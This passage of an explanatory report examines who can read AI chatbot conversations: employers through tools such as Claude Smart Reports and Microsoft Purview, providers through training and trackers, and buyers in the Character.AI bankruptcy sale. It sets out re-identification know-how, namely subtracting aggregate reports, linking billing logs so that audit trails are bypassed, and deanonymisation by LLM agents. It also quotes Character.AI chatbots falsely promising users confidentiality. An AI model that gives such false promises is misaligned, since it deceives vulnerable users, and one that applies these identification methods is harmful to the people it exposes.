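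The investigators picked out three of Caird's group chats. In one he had used "Arab" as part of an insult to a colleague. Caird explained that "the Arabs" is a nickname for supporters of Dundee United, a rival of the football club he followed, and that his colleague was one of them. The manager at his disciplinary hearing already knew the nickname and dropped that charge. On appeal, a second manager interviewed the colleague, who confirmed the explanation. The second manager still treated the words as a serious breach of BT's rules.

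In the other two chats, Caird had complained about the length of Islamophobia Awareness Month and mentioned a possible visit to Auschwitz. Colleagues replied with offensive remarks, and the managers faulted him for not challenging or reporting them. The tribunal found that neither manager could give clear evidence about the precise allegations for which BT had dismissed him. It ruled the dismissal unfair and awarded him £10,926.46.

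Two more Dundee employees won a similar case, *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc* (2026). According to the law firm PJH Law, a colleague wrote an angry message about someone at work that implied violence if taken literally, and the two replied in support. BT dismissed both for gross misconduct. Illingworth reports awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and quotes the judge's finding that the managers had "a completely closed mind". *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* (Vioque, 2026) reports that BT had not trained its staff on proper use of the platform.

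In these cases, a report about misuse of one platform led BT's investigators to read more than three months of messages. Some of what they found looked worse out of context than it had to the people in the chat. The same could easily happen with prompts, which people often write carelessly because they expect no human reader. Caird won, but the claim was only about unfair dismissal, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether BT should have read the messages at all.

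Prompts will lead to fewer complaints than Teams messages, because they normally go only to software and not to colleagues who may take offence and report them. Employers will therefore have less cause to search prompts, though flagging software or an unrelated investigation may still bring one to their attention.

### Why employers want to read chats

Employers have serious reasons for wanting this access, and the strongest is probably the risk of leaks. In autumn 2025, staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven put personal details of residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and other public AI sites. The uploads included documents under the Youth Act and CVs, and most came from departments that run care and support services. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts the case from reports by the Dutch broadcasters Omroep Brabant and NOS.

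The city discovered the leak by checking a sample of its outgoing internet traffic. On 23 October 2025 it notified the Dutch data protection authority and banned its staff from using public AI sites. At first it could not tell how much they had uploaded. NOS later reported that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month, and that OpenAI had not confirmed the city's request to delete them.

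Without some monitoring, the city of Eindhoven might never have learned that residents' information had leaked, and the residents had not chosen to take that risk. With a stored copy of the uploads, the city could also have identified and warned the people affected. But it found the leak by sampling traffic, without keeping a permanent archive of everyone's conversations. Software that blocked the documents before they left would have protected residents better than reading the chats afterwards, and would have revealed less about the staff.

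Financial companies have less choice about keeping and checking chats. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA, which supervises brokers, require firms to keep certain business records and supervise their staff. If a broker uses Claude to draft advice to a client, the firm may have to produce the conversation as one of those records. A firm that keeps every chat but never checks any could still fail in its duty to supervise. Anthropic's list of compatible products includes archives designed for these rules, and one of them, from Hadrius, also carries out automated surveillance.

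This is a good argument for keeping and reviewing conversations about regulated business. It applies much less to a bank employee's questions about her panic attacks, but software that archives a whole workplace account will store those too.

The third reason is to investigate harassment. If an employee complains that a colleague has been threatening her, her employer needs to find out what happened, and the colleague may have deleted his messages. His prompts might show that he asked a chatbot to make a threat sound more frightening, or they might support his claim that he never wrote it. An employer that refused on principle to look at them could fail the employee who complained, and sometimes the colleague she accused.

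Excessive monitoring also harms employers. The UK government links it to lower motivation, higher staff turnover and more conflict at work. Employees who expect someone to read their chats may move them to personal accounts on their own phones, where the employer cannot detect a leak of company data.

If the employee with the panic attacks files her complaint, an investigator might find prompts in which her manager planned how to push her out. But a search of her own mailbox for his name could also turn up her early drafts, including any accusations she had reconsidered and removed.

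## Anonymous and aggregate reports on staff use

Many employers want to know whether staff use the chatbot the company pays for, what they use it for and what it costs, without reading anyone's chats. Providers sell reports with this information, usually with some promise of anonymity.

Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone can turn the codes back into names. Data is anonymised only if no one can reasonably work out who it is about. An aggregate report gives counts or summaries about a group, not individual conversations, but it is not necessarily anonymous. For example, the average salary in a department with one employee reveals that employee's salary.

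Companies often write "anonymous" when they mean pseudonymised, so it helps to look at what each product puts on the screen.

| Product | What the employer sees | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude usage analytics | Each person's activity and spending, with email addresses | Named metadata |
| Microsoft Copilot Dashboard | Usage figures for groups of staff | Aggregate |
| Claude Smart Reports | Team totals, plus summaries of single sessions with "User" in place of a name | Partly aggregate, partly pseudonymised |
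| Microsoft Insider Risk Management | The text of flagged prompts and replies, with coded names | Pseudonymised |

### Usage dashboards

Claude's ordinary usage statistics identify individual users. According to Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans*, an owner can download a spending report that lists each user's email address, number of requests, amount of text processed and cost. Other pages rank the members with the most chats and the programmers who produce the most code.

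Employers can also feed these figures into their own software. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* lists the number of conversations, messages and uploaded files per person among the data available for a given day. Since July 2026, employees on some Enterprise plans have been able to see their own usage, unless the employer turns that view off.

Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard compares groups of employees without naming individuals. Viva Insights, the Microsoft product that includes the dashboard, can give an employer's analysts more detailed "row-level" data, in which each row describes one unnamed person. If a row included a job title that only one employee holds, removing her name would do little to hide her. Employers can let staff withdraw their email and meeting data from these rows, but Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* states that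 the opt-out does not cover Copilot usage.

### How Smart Reports work

Anthropic made Smart Reports generally available to Claude Enterprise customers on 28 October 2026. For a Smart Report, Claude reads the messages that ordinary dashboards only count. According to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), the feature was still off by default after the release, so an owner has to switch it on.

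According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, an administrator chooses a team, a period of up to the last 28 days and the products to cover, and can add questions for Claude to answer. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, sorts them into "workstreams" such as drafting or data analysis, and works out what each one cost. In Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), an engineer at the software company Wix puts the sample at tens of thousands of sessions per report.

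Besides totals, a finished Smart Report lets an administrator click on a workstream and open a list of its sessions, each with a date, the product used and a one-paragraph summary. Clio, Anthropic's own research tool for studying how people use Claude, handles chats more cautiously, summarising them in groups rather than one by one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes how Clio removes personal details, groups similar chats and summarises each group. A separate language model then grades every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

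By default, Smart Reports show "User" in place of each name and hide the session ID. An owner can turn on a second setting that gives viewers a button to reveal names. Names stay hidden until a viewer clicks the button, and Anthropic logs each use. The log could help an employer catch someone snooping. Anthropic's guide does not mention notifying employees when a viewer reveals their names.

Anthropic also restricts what the reports can cover, and employers cannot turn these restrictions off. The restricted topics are:

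- protected characteristics, such as race, religion, age, disability, gender identity and immigration status
- physical and mental health, including pregnancy, therapy, medication and medical leave
- union activity, including conversations in which colleagues discuss their pay or conditions
- complaints of harassment or discrimination, whistleblowing, and confidential legal advice about the workplace
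- political and religious views
- personal life, including family, relationships and money troubles
- feelings about a named person, or that person's morale

Administrators cannot ask Claude custom questions about these topics, and the report omits summaries of sessions that Claude places under them. Claude still reads those sessions and includes them in the aggregate analysis. The report's "Inefficiencies" section gives the number and cost of personal or off-topic sessions, next to the number of sessions that produced nothing usable.

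Anthropic also says that the report leaves out individual sessions and names when conversations are personal, but it does not say this about the other restricted topics. A session about organising a union might therefore still be listed with its date and product but no summary, and a viewer who knew the rules could guess why.

The message about panic attacks and a complaint against a manager falls under at least two restricted topics, so Claude should withhold its summary. A long session on a budget spreadsheet would be harder to classify if the employee mentioned her medication once. The protection works only if Claude recognises the topic, and Anthropic's guide gives no error rate for this.

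### Whether the safeguards matter

Anthropic tells employers not to use Smart Reports to evaluate individual performance or make employment decisions, but the software does little to enforce this. If attribution is on, a manager can open the list of the most expensive sessions and reveal who ran them. Owners can also let team leads, who often write appraisals, run reports on their own groups.

There is some reason to expect that employers will be tempted to judge staff by their AI use. 何 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議*, recalls a former Meta employee's allegation that the company tracked staff's AI usage and used it as a basis for layoffs. The same article cites a survey in which a quarter of US managers said they used AI often or always in layoff decisions. Neither point concerns Smart Reports, and an employer could already rank its staff by usage with the named spending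 report.

In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) criticises the product more sharply, describing it as workplace surveillance. Wilkins objects that managers can use it to judge how efficient workers seem, and doubts that the anonymisation will hold up. Claude Enterprise customers could already collect every conversation in full through the Compliance API, including those on all the restricted topics, so the headline goes too far if it suggests that Smart Reports gave employers their first view of these chats.

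That access also undermines the safeguards. A company that wants to know who has been asking about unions can export the full text and search it, whatever Smart Reports leave out. The restrictions still limit what some people at the company can see. A team lead, for example, may see only the reports. This is a real protection for an employee whose main fear is that her own manager will read her complaint, but it is much weaker against a head of personnel who can ask the Primary Owner for an export.

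Owners may be able to identify the person behind a session without its full text. Suppose a report shows that the team's most expensive chat took place on 14 October. On a plan that bills by usage, an owner could download that day's spending report and see which team member spent the most on chat. This would not work every time, but the owner would not have to use the button that reveals names, so presumably nothing would appear in the log.

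The strongest point in Wilkins's favour is that employers who would never have looked at staff chats may now look at summaries of them. Reading a month of a department's chats would take a person weeks, and few employers would pay for that. Claude produces a Smart Report in a few hours, and the first ten each month are free.

### Insider Risk Management

Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management combines signals from across an employer's Microsoft systems to find staff who may be stealing company secrets or leaking data, on purpose or by accident. Microsoft's *MC947048*, a notice to administrators, announced its extension to risky use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and ChatGPT Enterprise. The analysts who review its alerts see coded names instead of real ones by default.

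According to Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), published on 8 May, analysts can now open the prompts and replies connected with a risk indicator even if the employer has turned on what Microsoft calls anonymisation. The user's name stays coded until an analyst with the right permission reveals it, and Microsoft keeps an audit log. The feature is on by default, and Microsoft (2026) lists it as launched.

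heise's *Microsoft Purview*, a report by the German technology news site, compares the combination of anonymisation and readable prompts to a square circle. It opens by presenting the change as a new power to unmask users, which is slightly off, because the new element is the text. The criticism is still fair. A coded name hides the author of a log entry such as "copied 40 files to a USB stick" quite well, but the wording of a prompt can give its author away, as it can in Communication Compliance.

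Users see no change on their screens, and Microsoft's notice lists no impact on them. But if a flag on one of the employee's prompts led an analyst to her draft complaint, he could now read about her panic attacks without first having to justify revealing her name.

Microsoft has a reasonable case for the change. Analysts often cannot tell from an alert alone whether somebody pasted a real customer list or a made-up example into a chatbot. If they can read the prompt first, they can dismiss a false alarm without learning who wrote it. Under the older arrangement, they might have had to identify an innocent person to read the prompt.

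### What two reports can reveal about one person

Even a report with no names, summaries or text can expose someone if the employer can compare it with another. Suppose a team of eight shares a chatbot plan, and its manager receives a report for 1 to 28 September. One member then moves to another department. The manager reruns the report for the same dates, and the software counts only the seven remaining members.

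| 1 to 28 September | Team of eight | Remaining seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 400 | 336 | 64 |
| Personal or off-topic | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Cost | $200 | $164 | $36 |

The difference between the totals is the departed employee's own use. She had 64 conversations, 21 of them personal, at a cost of $36. Reporting averages instead of totals would not hide her use. The average was 50 conversations per person with eight employees and 48 with seven, and 8 × 50 − 7 × 48 is also 64.

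Even if the software counts past members correctly, the manager can estimate how many personal conversations the woman who left had by comparing September's report on eight people with October's on seven. If the other seven normally have between 6 and 12 a month in total, she had between 18 and 24 of September's 30, a range narrow enough to embarrass her.

An administrator could compare reports with and without a person even if no one leaves the team. Anthropic lets an Enterprise customer create up to 1,000 groups by hand and put each member in any number of them. The administrator could create one group of eight people and another with seven of them, then request a report on each. Sampling would make the comparison less precise in Smart Reports, since Claude might read different sessions each time. With a team this small, though, the sample might include almost every session.

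One common defence is a minimum group size, below which the software shows no figures. For group comparisons in the Copilot Dashboard, Microsoft sets the minimum at ten people by default, and an employer can lower it to five. Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* explains that small groups make it easier to guess at an individual. The same page describes a separate minimum for managers who want figures on their own team. That minimum is also at least five, but it includes the manager, so a manager with only four people under him could subtract his own use from the total to get theirs.

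Anthropic's guide to Smart Reports mentions no minimum group size. It recommends reports on a single team over the whole organisation because team reports are specific enough to act on. This advice is sensible for budget planning, but following it makes the groups smaller.

A minimum group size would not prevent the subtraction. At Microsoft's default of ten, the dashboard would hide both the team of eight and the team of seven. With a minimum of five, it would show both, and even at ten a manager could compare a team of eleven with a team of ten. According to Microsoft's *MC788977*, an earlier notice, figures for a whole organisation have no minimum. A better defence would be to refuse reports on two groups that differ by only a few people, or to add small random errors to the counts so that the difference means little.

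### Identifying people from what they write

Wilkins doubted Anthropic's anonymisation with an earlier case in mind. In December 2025 Anthropic removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews and published them. Its software had interviewed professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, showed within a day that some of the scientists could still be identified.

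Li (2026) outlines the method in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. A second model, with web search, looked for publications that matched each interview and rated its confidence in every candidate. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches rated "very high", then checked all the matches with that rating by hand. Seven interviews had such a match, and Li confirmed six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) stresses that the model was off-the-shelf.

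Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details as a courtesy, not as a privacy safeguard. Participants may have understood this differently, since the interview script in another part of the same collection included an assurance that nothing people shared would be personally attributed to them.

Wilkins's description of the interviews as "easily de-anonymized" fits the six but not the whole collection. Li tested only scientists who had talked about published research, and they are unusually easy to trace because their work is online under their names. A match to a paper with five authors also leaves five possible interviewees, although some matches were to single-author theses.

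In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler method to the same interviews and named 11 of 33 scientists. They judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them. For a firmer test, they studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, had a model summarise each person's writing, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

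These users were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that more careful people would be harder to find. But their other experiments suggest that identifying people would be easier in a workplace, because their system found a larger share of people when there were fewer candidates. When it matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, and was set so that nine in ten of its matches were correct, it found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. An employer trying to identify the author of a coded prompt may have only a few dozen candidates, or as few as eight.

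People are also easier to identify from a larger amount of text. In a test on Reddit, a large discussion site, the researchers tried to link two sets of one person's posts about films. At the same level of accuracy, they succeeded with 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single prompt stored under a person's code may reveal little about who wrote it, but a month of prompts under the same code would be much easier to trace.

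## Commercial use of conversations by providers

A provider receives users' chats automatically, unlike an employer, which has to arrange to see its staff's chats. Commercial use means using a conversation for the provider's own business, beyond answering the user and keeping the service running. The provider may train new models on the text, pay people to read samples of it, or use it to personalise replies and choose adverts. It may also let other companies' tracking software collect parts of a conversation, or sell the stored chats along with the business.

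### Training on chats

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting it to produce text more like the examples they give it. These examples can include chats and the files, images and voice recordings that users add to them.

In September 2025, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared six companies' terms for using chatbot conversations in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to find the notices shown to new users. They then sorted the provisions by hand, mostly using categories from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. The study covers what the companies disclose, which may differ from what they do.

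King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had agreed, but it announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless users refused. OpenAI and Microsoft also let users refuse. The researchers write that Google and Meta gave users no clear way to refuse, although their summary table lists one for Google.

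The companies differed more in which data they used for training. Amazon, Google and OpenAI stated that they might train on uploaded files, while Microsoft excluded their contents. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. If it did this to the employee's draft complaint, it would remove her manager's name but presumably leave her account of panic attacks before his meetings.

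The study's finding on defaults no longer holds for the new version of Microsoft's consumer Copilot. Google users can opt out of having their conversations used for training by turning off the "Keep activity" setting.

King and colleagues found that providers typically leave business customers' chats out of training. OpenAI, for example, includes them only if the organisation opts in. This exemption depends on the account, not the subject of the chat. If an employee drafts a work report in her personal account, the provider may train on it unless she has opted out. If she asks about panic attacks in a workplace account, the provider will usually leave that chat out.

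Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them later, though training on a chat does not let other users open it. King and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly got around the safeguards meant to stop models reproducing memorised text. The risk to any one conversation is probably small, but nobody can calculate it for a particular user.

### Human review

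Providers also pay people to read chats, because software can't always reliably assess whether a reply was useful or safe. Google and OpenAI both discuss human review for training in their policies, and both advise users not to type personal information that they would not want others to see. This advice is hard to follow for people who use a chatbot to talk about their health.

King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who worked on Meta's AI said they routinely saw identifying information in chats. The contractors shared material with the reporters, including private chats, and the reporters identified at least one person from it. Removing account details, as Google does, would not have kept those chats confidential, because the contractors could still have shared them.

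If a workplace account is exempt from training, its chats should also be exempt from human review for training. The provider's staff may still read chats that safety software has flagged, since that review serves a different purpose.

### Personalisation and advertising

When King and colleagues did their research, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered chatbots with memory features, which Microsoft and OpenAI turned on by default. ChatGPT could use its memories when writing web searches, some of which it sent to outside search companies. A detail that a user mentioned in one chat could therefore influence a search sent to another company during a later chat.

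Providers can also use what they know about someone to choose adverts. OpenAI and Microsoft had introduced advertising in ChatGPT and Copilot by April 2026, according to *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a TechCrunch report from October 2025 that Meta planned to sell adverts targeted using data from people's chats with its AI.

A provider can match adverts to chats itself, without showing the chats to the advertiser, and report only how many people saw each advert. If an employee asked about panic attacks and saw an advert for a meditation course, the company selling the course would not know who she was. But if she clicked on the advert, and the company had paid to reach people discussing anxiety, it could guess why she had come. It would also have her name once she signed up.

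Advertisers also want to know whether people who see an advert go on to buy something. This requires recognising the same person on the chatbot's site and the shop's site, so sites that carry adverts tend to use tracking software.

Employers pay for workplace accounts, so providers have less reason to show adverts there. Only a provider's contract with the employer prevents it from introducing them later, so the contract is the place to check whether adverts are allowed.

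### The providers' case

OpenAI calls its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", and there is some truth in the name. Real users write in ways that paid testers would not think of, so a model trained on their conversations may get better at helping other people. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help Copilot serve people with different regional languages and cultures. Training on real conversations about panic attacks might also make a chatbot safer by helping it recognise when someone needs urgent help.

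Providers also have to pay for the computers that serve people who use chatbots for free. Adverts bring in money directly, and chats supply training data that providers would otherwise have to buy or do without.

King and colleagues reply that most people never change a default setting, so a provider can't treat their silence as agreement. They think OpenAI's label works partly by making people feel guilty about refusing, and they point out that companies advertise the benefits of sharing chats without mentioning the risks. They recommend that providers ask permission before using people's chats and filter out personal information by default. Providers already ask business customers for permission, and those customers still benefit from better models.

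Anthropic's history supports this reply. The company was already a leading developer when it trained on consumer chats only with permission, so it is evidently possible to build good models that way. But it later dropped this policy, presumably because it expected the extra chats to be valuable, so a rule that providers must ask first would probably deprive them of some useful data. The argument about free service is stronger for advertising than for training, because a provider can show an advert without keeping the conversation afterwards.

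### What chatbot sites send to trackers

A tracker is a piece of another company's code that a website includes, usually to measure visits, fix errors or sell adverts. To find out what trackers receive from chatbots, Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbot sites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompt, the chat's web address, and the test user's name and email address, including in encoded forms. They repeated the test in private mode on the seven sites that had one.

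Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo. Gemini did send data to Google Analytics, but Google owns both. Twelve sites loaded advertising services, and one, SeaArt, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session.

| What the browser sent | Chatbot | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
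| The prompt and parts of the reply, in readable text | Genspark, SeaArt, ChatOn | Microsoft Clarity |
| The full prompt | Genspark | Google Maps |
| A page title with words from the prompt | Claude, Manus | Intercom, a customer-support service |
| Name and email address | Claude, Mistral | Intercom |
| Email address and internet address | Character.AI | Statsig, a service for testing features |
| Email address in coded form | SeaArt | TikTok |

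Microsoft Clarity is a "session replay" tool, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so that a site's owner can see where people get stuck. On a chatbot's page, that includes the conversation. Clarity also collected users' names and email addresses on Genspark, so if the employee had used Genspark for her complaint, Clarity could have received the text along with those details.

The same email address always produces the same code, so TikTok can match a coded address to the person's activity on any other site that sends the code. Fifteen chatbots also sent outside companies the web address or reference number of the chat. These identifiers reveal what the user wrote only if outsiders can open the link, but either one lets a recipient connect several pieces of information to the same conversation.

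Private modes worked well against trackers. The researchers found 47 outside companies across all 20 chatbots, but only three across the seven that had a private mode when it was turned on. None of the three received any of the content or identity details the researchers were looking for. This is a good reason for people using their own accounts to choose a temporary chat for questions about their health.

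Users would have struggled to learn this from the privacy policies. All 20 policies disclosed in general terms that the company might collect and use data for purposes like analytics or advertising, but eight did not name the outside companies that Jazlan and colleagues observed receiving data. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but not Clarity, the one that received the conversation itself. Claude's policy was better, with a broad list of recipients and the kinds of data they get.

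The researchers used one prompt per session and ran their tests in Chrome, which lacks the tracking protection in Safari and Firefox, so users of those browsers might expose less. The researchers could see only what left the browser, not anything a provider later passed on from its own servers. They did not test phone apps or set out to compare workplace accounts. They did find that Claude sent Datadog, a monitoring service, a cookie that identifies the organisation whose account is active, so a business plan may still involve outside services.

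### Leaks and harvesting

Chats can also reach people whom neither the user nor the provider intended to see them. OpenAI once offered a feature that let search engines list users' shared chats, and King and colleagues report that it withdrew the feature after a public backlash. They also examined Amazon's Nova and found that Amazon published shared chats, without the user's name, in a form that search engines could list.

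Someone who shares a link to a chat probably expects only the recipient to read it. If the employee shared her draft complaint with a colleague this way, a stranger might find it by searching for her manager's name.

Browser extensions can also expose conversations. Jazlan and colleagues cite an earlier audit, which two of them helped conduct, of extensions that add an AI assistant to the browser. It found that these extensions shared web page content, users' prompts and identifying details with trackers. Neither the provider's privacy settings nor a workplace plan can prevent this, although an employer can control which extensions its staff install on managed devices.

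Theft from a provider would be worse, because one intruder could take years of conversations from many people at once. The amount at risk depends on how much the provider keeps. King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping at least some chats indefinitely. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that all six companies appear to do so, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

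### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. According to a court filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the platform has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it. Several families have sued the company, blaming its chatbots for suicides and other harm.

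The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, using a procedure that allows a business to sell its assets under court supervision. The assets for sale potentially included chat histories. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer them, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

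Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general from US states and the District of Columbia asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. They worried, among other things, that a buyer could reverse the limits the company had voluntarily placed on children's use (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions the states had set.

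The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, also intervened, and the Trustee's office called the privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed personal information to be transferred if the company changed ownership, but the company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office wanted to see the earlier versions and to know what the company had told users about the changes.

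The chatbots themselves had also assured users of privacy. Smalley reports that when someone asked whether conversations were private, the chatbot replied that it would not share anything without permission. In a test by consumer groups, a "therapist" character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this promise from the states' first notice. A distressed user could easily have believed it, but a chatbot can generate such a promise whatever the company's policy is, so it is not evidence of how the company will treat a chat.

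On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the consumer platform. The company, which its founders had registered the day before, offered $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

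By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who filed a formal objection. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts were for sale, including more than 2.1 million accounts that belonged to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and other metadata, plus a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Some chats dealt with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

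Under the terms at that point, the buyer could have resold the chats and would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The attorneys general cited the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" and asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction held on 1 December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The buyer would get the brand, website, apps, AI models and users' information, including their accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney would pay $20 million for other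 assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

Character.AI denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and that users' information has to move with it so that they can continue their chats. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, but the company could ask each user before transferring their information. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer.

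The company has also announced that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts, or data associated with them, to the buyer. This addresses the attorneys general's most serious objection, though perhaps not completely. They had also asked the court to exclude chats that people wrote as minors, and someone who is now 19 may have confided in a "therapist" character at 15. Children who registered with a false age may also have accounts that look like adults'.

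Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones argues that deleting children's chats would not remove what a model had learned from them. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models in comparable cases. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any models it had built with data collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme. The attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, but Character.AI's announcement lists the AI models among the assets the buyer will get, with no exceptions.

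Employers can protect themselves from a sale like this better than individual users can. A large employer can negotiate a contract that requires the provider to return or delete the employer's chats before ownership changes. Someone with a personal account has to accept the provider's terms, which the provider may rewrite while looking for a buyer.

The court still has to approve the sale. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete the deal around 31 December. Users who don't want the new owner to have their chats would do better to request deletion before then, because the terms the attorneys general objected to would not have required the buyer to honour a later request.

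## Emotional-support chatbots, including those an employer pays for

An employee who wants to talk about her panic attacks could open a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, sign up for a companion or therapy app, or use a wellbeing service that her employer pays for. The conversations might look similar, but different companies would hold the chat logs and owe her different duties.

The provider of a general chatbot holds the conversation log under its ordinary consumer terms. It must obey general privacy law and keep its own promises, but it does not have a therapist's duty of confidentiality, even if the user treats the chatbot as a therapist.

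If someone signs up for a companion app such as Replika, the app company holds the log of their conversations. Its own privacy policy is the main limit on what it can do with the log, though some US state laws also apply. The log may also pass to a new owner, as Character.AI's users have learned.

With an employer-paid service, the app company normally also holds the log. But the employer is the customer and may want reports, so the contract between the two companies matters as much as the terms the employee accepts. Some of these services also employ human therapists, whose professional duty of confidentiality may not cover a chatbot in the same app.

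### Why HIPAA covers some conversations and not others

The main US law on the privacy of medical information is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health plans, to most doctors, therapists and clinics, and to the firms that process their insurance claims. HIPAA calls these "covered entities". It also applies to "business associates", the companies that handle patients' information for covered entities.

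HIPAA protection therefore depends on who holds the information, however sensitive it is. HIPAA normally protects what the employee tells her therapist about the panic attacks, but not the same words typed into ChatGPT on her personal account. Most chatbot services built on language models are not covered entities, as Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. Many mental-health apps are also marketed as "wellness" products, which helps them avoid regulation as medical devices.

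HIPAA can cover some conversations in an app but not others. According to Headspace's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company's US therapists and psychiatrists are covered entities under HIPAA, and Headspace is their business associate. Headspace describes its chatbot, Ebb, as neither a therapist nor a replacement for clinical care, so a conversation with Ebb probably falls outside HIPAA unless it becomes part of someone's treatment. If an employee described her panic attacks to a Headspace therapist and then to Ebb, HIPAA might protect only the first conversation.

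Legal protection also depends on how the employer provides the service. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA covers identifiable information from a wellness programme that is part of the employer's group health plan, but generally not from one the employer offers directly. An employee is unlikely to know which kind she has, since the app would look the same.

HIPAA also has exceptions. For example, a therapist may disclose information without the patient's permission to prevent a serious and imminent threat, and a court can order disclosure.

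### What users believe

In August and September 2024, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used a general chatbot for mental-health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it.

Seven of the 21 believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. One assumed that she had agreed to something like a therapist's confidentiality form when she clicked to accept ChatGPT's terms. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed, and 13 had never read a privacy policy.

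Thirteen participants named unwanted sharing with employers, insurers or other outsiders as a main concern, and one feared that her problems could count against her in job applications. Ten had found ways to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and dates. A woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to treat her as a character in a book. This would keep her name out of the log, though a long enough story might still identify her.

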